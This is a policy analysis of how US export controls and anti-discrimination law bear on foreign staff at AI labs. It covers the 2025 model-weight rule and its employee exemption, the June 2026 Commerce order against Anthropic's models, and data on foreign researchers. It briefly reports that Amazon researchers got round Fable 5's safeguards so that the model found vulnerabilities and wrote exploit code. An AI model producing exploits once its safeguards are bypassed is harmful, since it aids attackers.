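Jonal's settlement is good evidence that the department still reads the law the same way. Because the investigation began in 2022, it is only weak evidence of how much priority the department now gives such cases. Its newer cases mostly have a different purpose. The Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* lists 19 matters from January 2025 to July 2026. Eleven concern job advertisements, and in at least six of those the advertisements favored H-1B holders over citizens and other protected workers. In one case an AI tool had generated the unlawful advertisements, which is a reason to have a trained person check AI-written advertisements.

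The department also still pursues employers over document demands like those at General Motors. In June 2026 Whirlpool agreed to pay $125,000 in penalties and set up a $100,000 back-pay fund, after the department found that one of its sites had demanded unnecessary documents from noncitizens and dismissed people who did not provide them. The department's summary does not mention export controls.

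### Small fines beside export penalties

| Employer | Civil penalty | Scale of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, 2018 | $132,000 | 36 positions, or about $3,700 each |
| Honda Aircraft, 2019 | $44,626 | At least 25 postings, or at most about $1,800 each |
| General Motors, 2023 | $365,000 | Company hiring practices over about two years |
| Jonal Laboratories, 2025 | None | An unannounced policy |

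Together these penalties come to about $542,000, less than a fifth of what Precision Castparts paid the State Department for letting foreign employees see controlled data. The gap is wider per violation, with Precision Castparts paying $125,000 per charge, 34 times what Clifford Chance paid per position. The maximum penalty for one discriminatory advertisement was $4,730 in July 2026, while the maximum for one ITAR violation is at least $1.27 million.

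Discrimination cases can still be expensive when they affect many people, because a judge can order an employer to hire those it turned away and give them back pay for a period starting up to two years before the complaint. Apple agreed in 2023 to pay up to $25 million, including $18.25 million for back pay, over recruitment practices that disadvantaged citizens and other protected workers. A large employer that wrongly excluded refugees for years could face similar claims, although Apple's case did not concern export controls.

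Turning away a refugee or other protected worker does not reduce a firm's export risk. A manager who compares only the fines might still think it safer to exclude anyone whose status looks complicated. If that person is a refugee, the firm loses an engineer it could have put to work immediately, to avoid a status check that takes a few minutes.

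## The 2025 rule on model weights and its exemption for employees

The United States first put an export control on AI model weights in January 2025. Under the control, an AI lab usually would not have needed a license to give a foreign engineer access to the weights. The government never enforced the control and later withdrew it, but the text still shows how regulators treated foreign staff when they first wrote such a rule.

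The control on model weights was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule covered exports of advanced chips. It took effect on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but companies did not have to comply until May 15.

### Which weights the rule covered

BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. A copy saved halfway through a training run of exactly 10²⁶ operations would have been below the threshold.

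BIS measured models by training compute because it considered this a reasonable proxy for performance, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It left smaller models uncontrolled because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

Published weights were exempt regardless of the model's size. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold and thought the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. A developer could also add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training to a published model without making the resulting model subject to the control.

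The rule also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since a better model was already publicly available. The control would therefore have narrowed as open-weight models improved. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators found GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. On that evidence, the control would by then have covered little more than the newest generation of American models.

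4E091 covered only model weights. BIS reasoned that model architectures and supporting code were often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, and that an adversary who had them still couldn't use the model without its weights. It also acknowledged that proprietary algorithmic advances let closed labs get more capability from the same computing power, which is a reason to protect some research secrets too. But a foreign researcher could discuss training methods with colleagues without raising any export issue under this entry.

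### A license requirement for every country

The rule required a license to export controlled weights anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some recipients. The relaxations depended on a list of 19 places: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

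| Who gets access | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Company headquartered in a listed country, at a site outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | License exception, if the place of storage meets BIS's security guidelines |
| Company headquartered anywhere else | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Permanent regular employee of a company headquartered in a listed country, in a deemed export | No license under the worldwide requirement |
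| Customer using the model through an app or programming interface | No new restriction |

BIS gave several reasons for being so strict. Labs build safeguards into their models to stop them from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. Weights are also easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them could permanently use everything the model can do, and the government would struggle to stop further copies from spreading.

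Without an exemption for employees, the worldwide license requirement would have been unusually hard on AI labs. A lab would have had to determine whether it needed a license for each visa holder with access to the weights, even Canadians, who rarely need one for other EAR technology.

### The words of the exemption

Under the regulation, the worldwide license requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for 'permanent regular employees'" of qualifying companies. A deemed reexport is a release abroad to a national of a third country. A company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. The United States is on the list, so American labs qualify, and BIS names the United States separately in the preamble, its published explanation of the rule, to make this clear.

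The exemption therefore depends on where the employer has its headquarters, while ordinary deemed-export law depends on the employee's citizenship or permanent residency. This could reverse the usual result. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American lab would not have needed a license under the worldwide requirement to open the weights, but a British engineer at the California branch of an Indian company would not have been exempt, because India is not on the list.

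A full-time employee who is a Chinese national is the easiest case, and probably the most important one for American labs. She needs a license for much other controlled technology, but the exemption does not exclude Chinese nationals. It would no longer cover her if she lost her job or moved to a company that did not qualify.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers contractors. The preamble refers to "persons employed by" qualifying companies, but the regulation limits the exemption to permanent regular employees, as defined in another section of the EAR. A consultant hired for a three-month project is not a permanent regular employee in the ordinary sense. Someone who has worked full time at the lab for years through a staffing agency has a stronger case, but it depends on whether the definition covers agency workers. If it doesn't, the lab would have to get a license for that person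 or keep them away from the weights.

The exemption is unclear for visiting academics because it does not clearly require the employer to be the lab that holds the weights. Read literally, it could cover a Chinese professor with a permanent post at a Canadian university who spends a semester at an American lab, because her employer is in a listed country. A professor visiting from an Indian university would not qualify unless the lab gave him a permanent job. A doctoral student on a stipend might not qualify either, since he may not be anyone's employee. BIS might well have rejected the literal reading, and a cautious lab would have asked the agency before relying on it.

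When an employee works abroad, the lab also has to consider where it sends the weights. Suppose an American lab sends them to its London office, where a Chinese national on the permanent staff opens them. Sending the files to London is an actual export, which the exemption does not cover, but the lab could use the license exception if its storage was secure enough. Showing them to the Chinese employee there is a deemed reexport, which the exemption covers. If she worked in Shanghai instead, the lab would need a license to send her the weights, and BIS said in the preamble that it would presume denial for destinations not on the list.

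The exemption removed only the worldwide license requirement, so nationality still mattered in a few cases. BIS separately controlled the same weights on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Even an American lab therefore seems to have needed a license to share them with an Iranian engineer on a work visa. The EAR's other restrictions on end users also still applied.

The wording probably also left an unintended gap. A company qualified if either it or its parent had its headquarters in a listed country, so a California company with a Chinese parent appeared to qualify. But BIS stated in the preamble that companies with parents outside the listed countries could not use the license exception, and it warned cloud providers that such a company might pass weights to its parent.

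### Why BIS may have exempted employees

BIS explained most of the rule at length but gave no reason for this exemption. It did not conclude in the text that the burden of licensing foreign staff would outweigh the benefits, though the exemption is easy to read that way.

The rest of the preamble suggests some motives. BIS described its strategy as focused on the physical location of weights and large chip clusters, and a foreign engineer who opens the weights in San Francisco does not move them abroad. It also stressed that export controls must preserve American leadership in AI, which would have been difficult if labs had been unable to use much of their staff while waiting for licenses. And BIS believed that developers already held their most advanced weights closely, so the exemption may have seemed to add little risk.

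The October 2022 chip controls were also a precedent, since they exempted some releases to Chinese nationals inside the United States. The Commerce inspector general's warning about that exemption applies fairly well to weights too. If a single theft could do permanent damage, as BIS argued, then an employee with access is an obvious risk, whether or not the employer is American. The exemption for weights would not have made theft legal, since carrying them to another country would still have been an export, but it would have left the vetting of foreign staff almost entirely to the labs.

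The exemption is fairly good evidence that regulators wanted to avoid disrupting labs' workforces, but it shows little about how much disruption they expected.

### The paperwork estimate and the public response

In the rule, BIS estimated only the paperwork involved in compliance. It expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to produce 800 additional submissions. It estimated that an application through its online licensing system would take 29.6 minutes and that a submission for a license exception would take an average of 1.5 hours. The 800 submissions would therefore take companies between about 395 hours, if all were applications, and 1,200 hours, if all were for license exceptions. At $100 an hour, they would cost between about $39,000 and $120,000.

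Like other official paperwork estimates, these cover only the forms, not the work of classifying models, securing data centers and deciding who may open which files. BIS did not say how many of the 800 submissions would concern weights. Because of the exemption, very few would have concerned employees.

BIS accepted public comments only after issuing the rule, as export control law allows. The Federal Register lists 67 comments on the rule's docket. The objections in the press were about chips and diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD warned that the limits could push countries toward Chinese technology, and that the European Commission disliked having some EU members in a second tier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could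 not count on American AI.

None of these objections was about foreign employees. That is only weak evidence that labs found the staff provisions acceptable, because the exemption gave them little to complain about and the chip limits threatened far more revenue. It does not suggest that labs would have accepted the same control without the exemption.

### Withdrawal and what remains

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and promised a replacement.

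4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months, during which labs had only the government's assurance that it would not enforce the entry. BIS rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule "has never been enforced". No lab's experience can therefore show whether the exemption worked as intended or how BIS would have treated contractors.

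The November rule is mainly about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. It kept a few of the 2025 provisions on chips, including a license exception for manufacturing, but removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Removing that entry left the exemption for employees with no purpose.

The repeal leaves no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically for model weights. Unless another entry covers them, closed weights are presumably EAR99 and would rarely need a license. Labs still have to obey sanctions and the EAR's restrictions on particular users and military uses, which apply whether or not an item is on the list.

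BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by letter. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations. Mondaq notes that the department reportedly relied on the export control statute and the EAR's rules on military-intelligence uses, not on 4E091 with its exemption for employees.

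## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national, including those on its own staff, could access its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, one of the most advanced available (National Law Review, 2026).

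Commerce withdrew the whole requirement after 18 days, but the episode is still the most direct evidence of what happens when the government applies a license requirement to an AI lab's foreign staff.

### The letter and the government's reasons

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work under its Project Glasswing program.

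Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an is-informed letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a repost of a trade-press article, the order covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online system. The license requirement would last until BIS sent another letter to change or end it.

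Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials worried that some partners using Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

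The administration was also unhappy with Anthropic because it thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

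None of these reasons concerns Anthropic's employees. The order applied to the company's foreign staff because it covered every foreign national everywhere, so it is poor evidence that officials considered foreign staff at AI labs a particular danger.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied the same day but disputed the grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company said that the vulnerabilities the jailbreak exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

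Anthropic later tested this claim by trying to reproduce the exploit demonstration with eight other models. All eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. If these results are right, the order kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. But the results are the company's own and cover only the jailbreak in Amazon's report, so someone might still have found a worse one.

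Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company said that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, labs would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Reuters reports that over 80 people from the cybersecurity industry, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter.

The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), was less sympathetic. He thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should have expected a government to believe it.

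### Why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

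More time would have helped only partly. Many people use a model through their employer's software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee typed it. An automated agent may also send requests on behalf of a team of both U.S. and foreign nationals. Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their employees' nationality and block the foreign nationals. During the suspension, Anthropic did change its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumed was an effort to comply with the order.

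Employees are a much easier problem, because a company knows whom it sponsors for visas and its access systems already identify each person who logs in. Anthropic could probably have listed the affected staff within days, although it would have needed to separate out refugees and people with asylum, whom export law treats as US persons. It has not publicly explained how it handled internal access, or whether its American employees kept using the two models while customers could not.

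### Which employees the order covered

Anthropic and Reuters describe the order as covering "foreign nationals", while a Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq (2026) uses the legal term, "foreign person". Employees with green cards are foreign nationals but not foreign persons under the EAR. The letter applied a license requirement under the EAR, so the EAR definition very likely governed, and these employees could have kept their access.

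Press coverage was often imprecise about whom the order covered. Kahn wrote that it covered Anthropic's "non-citizen employees", a group that includes permanent residents. He also reported a prediction by Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. A researcher born in China may be a US citizen, a permanent resident or a visa holder, and only the visa holder would have needed a license. Lists of executives "locked out" of their own company's models are also unreliable if they go by birthplace or family origin.

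### How Commerce lifted the requirement

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order, and Commerce lifted it in two steps.

On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a license to share Mythos 5 with its own foreign-national employees or with more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex and their foreign-national employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

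The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards without a license, but needed one for the version Anthropic had made safer for the public. This was most likely because the negotiators dealt with the trusted partners first and had not yet settled the terms for a public release.

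On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls entirely. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff begins | June 12 | June 12 |
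| Requirement for them ends | June 26 | June 30 |
| Length | 14 days | 18 days |
| Weekdays affected, after the first evening | 10 | 12 |

Mythos 5 did not become widely available after June 30. In July, only approved American institutions could use it, according to a National Law Review article on choosing AI models. By then no license requirement prevented wider release, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to expand access.

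Like the 2025 rule on model weights, the June 26 letter exempted foreign staff according to their employer rather than their nationality. The letter exempted "foreign national employees", while the 2025 rule exempted only "permanent regular employees". Contractors and visiting researchers may still have fallen outside the letter's exemption.

Commerce has now twice decided that a lab's foreign employees did not need individual licenses. In 2025 it decided this before the control took effect, and in 2026 after two weeks. It did not publish its reasons for either decision.

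### What the order cost

The most visible effect was on customers, who went without Fable 5 from the evening of June 12 until July 1. Anthropic described it as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company has not published the revenue it lost, but its total revenue gives a rough upper limit. In May it was earning at a rate of more than $47 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress. At that rate, its revenue from all products over the period would have been about $2.4 billion. The loss must have been far smaller, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when access ended.

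Negotiating with officials and fixing the safeguards also took up staff time. Senior technical employees traveled to Washington or met officials online. Others trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a small inconvenience for Fable 5 users that continued after the controls ended.

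Some of Anthropic's new commitments will cost it money for much longer. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, significant computing power for government testing, and research teams for shared priorities. It also said it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively addressing security problems. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it would probably have spent some of this money anyway.

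The cost of restricting Anthropic's foreign-national staff is unknown. Anthropic did not disclose in its two statements how many employees needed a license, which projects they worked on or what they did in the meantime. Its account of the two weeks covers customers, safeguards and the government.

An engineer who used Fable 5 mainly to write code could presumably switch to Opus 4.8, as customers did, so the loss was the difference between the two models for two or three weeks. This was probably an annoyance for most employees, but someone whose job was to test or improve Fable 5 itself would have had no such substitute.

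The safeguards team is the most worrying example. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from other teams. It needed these people to fix the jailbreak. If a substantial number of them were on visas, the order cut off part of the team from the model and may have delayed the fix that the government wanted, depending on how much of the work required direct access.

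Predictions about longer-term damage are even weaker. Marcus expected researchers to leave, and Kahn and Bove thought the order could hurt Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Kahn and Marcus wrote within hours of the order, before anyone knew it would be over by the end of the month. But a visa holder deciding whether to stay at an American lab might well care more about the chance of another order than about the days already lost.

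The episode is also a poor test of licensing, because Anthropic got its staff exempted through negotiation. The company's account mentions no license applications. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days, licenses requested on the following Monday might have arrived in mid-August. A team can get through two weeks by reordering its work and using an older model, but a two-month wait for each new hire or new model would be harder to work around. Scaling the June losses up to a full year would therefore be misleading, even if they were known.

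### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick based the order on two legal powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

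Critics of the order raised three main legal objections.

The order's geographic reach is open to question. Section 744.22 covers particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order required a license for a British user in London and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. The government could answer that anyone with access can pass on what the models produce, though the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost anything people can share online.

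Another is whether an AI model counts as "technology" at all. Under the EAR, technology is information required for some item, and the letter did not identify one for which Fable or Mythos was required, according to the same analysis. The 2025 rule had avoided this difficulty by naming model weights in a control list entry of their own, ECCN 4E091. (The regulatory definition of technology does mention "models", but that word dates from 1996 at the latest and plainly did not refer to AI.)

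The most important objection is that using a model remotely had not counted as an export. BIS took this view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them since. A customer who runs a program on someone else's server receives the results, but not the source code or the technology behind the program. Fable 5 users are in much the same position, since they type a request and receive an answer while the weights stay on the server.

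The EAR's definition of a release supports the same conclusion, because asking a model to fix code reveals very little about how to build the model. An answer could itself contain controlled technology, such as manufacturing details for a restricted chip. Whether that answer required a license would depend on its content and who received it, which is a much narrower question than whether access to the whole model requires one.

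A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The Mayer Brown lawyers treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials increasingly suspect that access to an advanced capability is itself a strategically significant transfer, even if the technology never leaves the country. This is a sensible concern about a model that can find and exploit software flaws, since an attacker can use the model without owning a copy. It is a better argument for passing the bill than for interpreting the existing regulations to cover remote access.

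The objection is weaker for a lab's own employees. Most of them probably use a finished model much as customers do, and BIS's old opinions would help them equally. But some engineers can open the weights or the source code used to train the model, which gives them far more than the model's answers. A court could have ruled that customers' access was not an export and still upheld the license requirement for those engineers, who would be the hardest people for a lab to replace.

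On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members questioned the Commerce Department's action. They described it as a significant new application of export controls to AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers*, 2026).

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

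On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government in Washington over the order. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement.

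Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building it into its products. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion anticipated the reply that Anthropic had chosen to cut everyone off, and maintained that Anthropic had only obeyed the government under threat of penalties.

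Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", in a filing quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A company seeking an urgent court order has an incentive to describe its losses in strong terms, and Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for at most three days before the shutdown. Even so, its complaint that the order had sidelined its engineers is one of the few specific accounts of how the episode affected technical staff.

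No judge ruled on the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order. Anthropic itself never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer suggested that cooperating may have been faster and more effective than suing, which was probably true for Anthropic. But the government's legal theory remains untested, and other labs would have to decide within hours how to respond to a similar letter.

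Even a ruling in Legion's favor might have done little to help foreign staff in the United States. Legion's Canadian developers used the model from abroad as customers, so the court could have decided the case without considering what an AI lab may show a foreign engineer in its own office.

### Other labs and later rules

OpenAI accepted limits on its next launch without receiving such an order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step taken at the government's request and, according to Axios, called the government's reviews unsustainable. The reported limits covered which customers could use the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI had to restrict its own foreign employees' access.

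Amazon, Microsoft and Google started working with Anthropic on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Their stated purpose is to coordinate their response to security flaws. If labs and officials agree on a scale, a minor jailbreak is less likely to set off another sudden order, which would also protect foreign staff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that BIS does not necessarily send is-informed letters to other departments for review, as it does with license applications, and that it had not sent this one. BIS could therefore impose the requirement on Anthropic's staff without review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments, although those departments would normally have reviewed an application to restore one engineer's access.

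Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. A lab with many visa holders has an extra reason to cooperate, since a letter like the one Anthropic received could interrupt its internal work as well as its sales.

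The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated on October 14, 2026, records the June restrictions and their removal but no second export order against Anthropic. BIS repealed the control on model weights in November but kept its power to impose license requirements through is-informed letters. A lab's foreign staff could therefore face a new requirement with as little warning as Anthropic's staff had.

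## Foreign nationals at AI labs and the effects of restricting them

The big AI labs don't seem to publish how many of their researchers are foreign persons, so outsiders don't know how many employees a permanent control would cover. Journalists and analysts usually rely on figures about where researchers were born or went to college. These tend to overstate the number who would need a license, because many researchers from abroad have become citizens or permanent residents.

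### Four ways to count foreign researchers

Only foreign persons, as export law defines them, can need a license to see controlled technology. The other common measures count different people:

| Measure | Counts people who need no license | Misses people who may need one |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born | Naturalized citizens, green-card holders, refugees | Almost nobody |
| Foreign-educated | The same groups, plus Americans who studied abroad | Visa holders who went to college in the United States |
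| Non-citizen | Green-card holders, refugees, people with asylum | Nobody |
| Foreign person | People whose country needs no license for that technology | Nobody |

A survey that infers nationality from college degrees would count a Canadian on a work visa as American if he studied at Stanford, although his employer may need an export license to share controlled technology with him.

Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* listed Anthropic staff who might have lost access in June, including a researcher with "EB-1 visa status". EB-1 is a green-card category, and anyone who already has a green card needs no license.

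### Where researchers went to college

The best data on where AI researchers come from covers people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It found that 57 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 13 percent in the United States, while 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States.

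Carnegie also reports that 89 percent of the American-educated authors worked in the United States. Together, these figures imply that only about a third of the authors working in the United States went to college there. The share was similar in 2019, at 31 percent, with another 27 percent from Chinese colleges, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

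Sheehan and Zhuang also looked up 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who were working or studying in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The study did not record their immigration status. Many of the 87 have probably become permanent residents, though Chinese applicants often wait years for a green card.

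Conference authors are also an imperfect sample of lab staff. Only 41 of the 87 work for companies, and labs that keep their best research secret will have fewer authors at conferences.

Most figures from inside companies are anecdotal. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants educated abroad, and that seven were born in China. The group is tiny, and Meta picked its members for their eminence, so some may well have already been permanent residents or citizens.

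### Students and visas

Data on graduate students matches the legal test most closely, because it groups permanent residents with citizens. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that international students made up 79.7 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities in 2023. The share was 75.2 percent in electrical and computer engineering and 61.7 percent in mathematics and statistics.

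The figures come from a federal survey of about 114,000 computing students, so they are reliable for students. But labs also hire experienced people, who have had more time to get green cards, and some international students leave after they graduate. The share of foreign persons at a lab is therefore probably well below 80 percent.

The only recent figures for individual labs are H-1B visa filings. OpenAI had 63 certified applications in January to March 2026, up from 20 a year earlier, and Anthropic had 59, up from 10. Business Today (2026) attributes these figures to a Business Insider analysis of Labor Department data.

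The count is of labor condition applications, which an employer has to file with the department before petitioning for an H-1B worker. It is a poor measure of staff, partly because one application can cover several jobs. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026), the 115,054 applications it certified in those three months covered 307,207 positions and included applications for two smaller visa programs. An application may also concern an existing employee who has changed jobs, and some never lead to a visa.

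Certified positions can far outnumber approved petitions. The Labor Department certified 7,663 positions for Nvidia in the six months to March 2026, but the immigration service approved only 563 of the company's petitions for initial H-1B employment in all of fiscal year 2025.

The filings also leave out foreign persons on other visas, such as recent graduates still working on student visas. They cover only a single quarter, while a lab's licensing burden depends on everyone who works there.

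The researchers He and Eckhardt, of the Economic Innovation Group, estimate from visa records that H-1B workers make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. They identified AI workers mainly by job title, applied the AI share of filings to the annual visa cap for 2020 to 2025, and assumed that every worker stayed six years. Estimates of the total number of AI jobs range from about 50,000 to 200,000, so the percentage could be far off. It also leaves out other visas and covers the whole country, not the few labs that build the most advanced models.

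### No good estimate of the licensable share

This evidence doesn't give a defensible range for the share of lab researchers who would need a license. The 4.3 percent estimate is probably too low for a frontier lab and the 80 percent figure for students is probably too high, but neither is a firm limit. People inside the labs have also been vague in public. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The article gives no number, and non-citizens include green-card holders, who would not need a license.

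Anyone estimating the cost of a control therefore has to assume the foreign-national share of technical staff and try several values. A range of 10 to 50 percent would be reasonable, but it is a guess. A lab could replace it with the actual figure from its personnel records.

The number of licenses would also depend on the control's scope. A worldwide requirement like the June order covers every foreign person with access, while one aimed at China would cover far fewer. Some researchers may need a license even if the government never controls models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an essay reposted by Homeland Security Newswire, points out that testing a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to the person running the test.

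### What firms do when they cannot hire foreign specialists

The best-known study of this question, Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), is about visas. The government cut the number of H-1B visas in 2004. Glennon linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates, and compared firms that depended heavily on H-1B workers with those that depended on them less.

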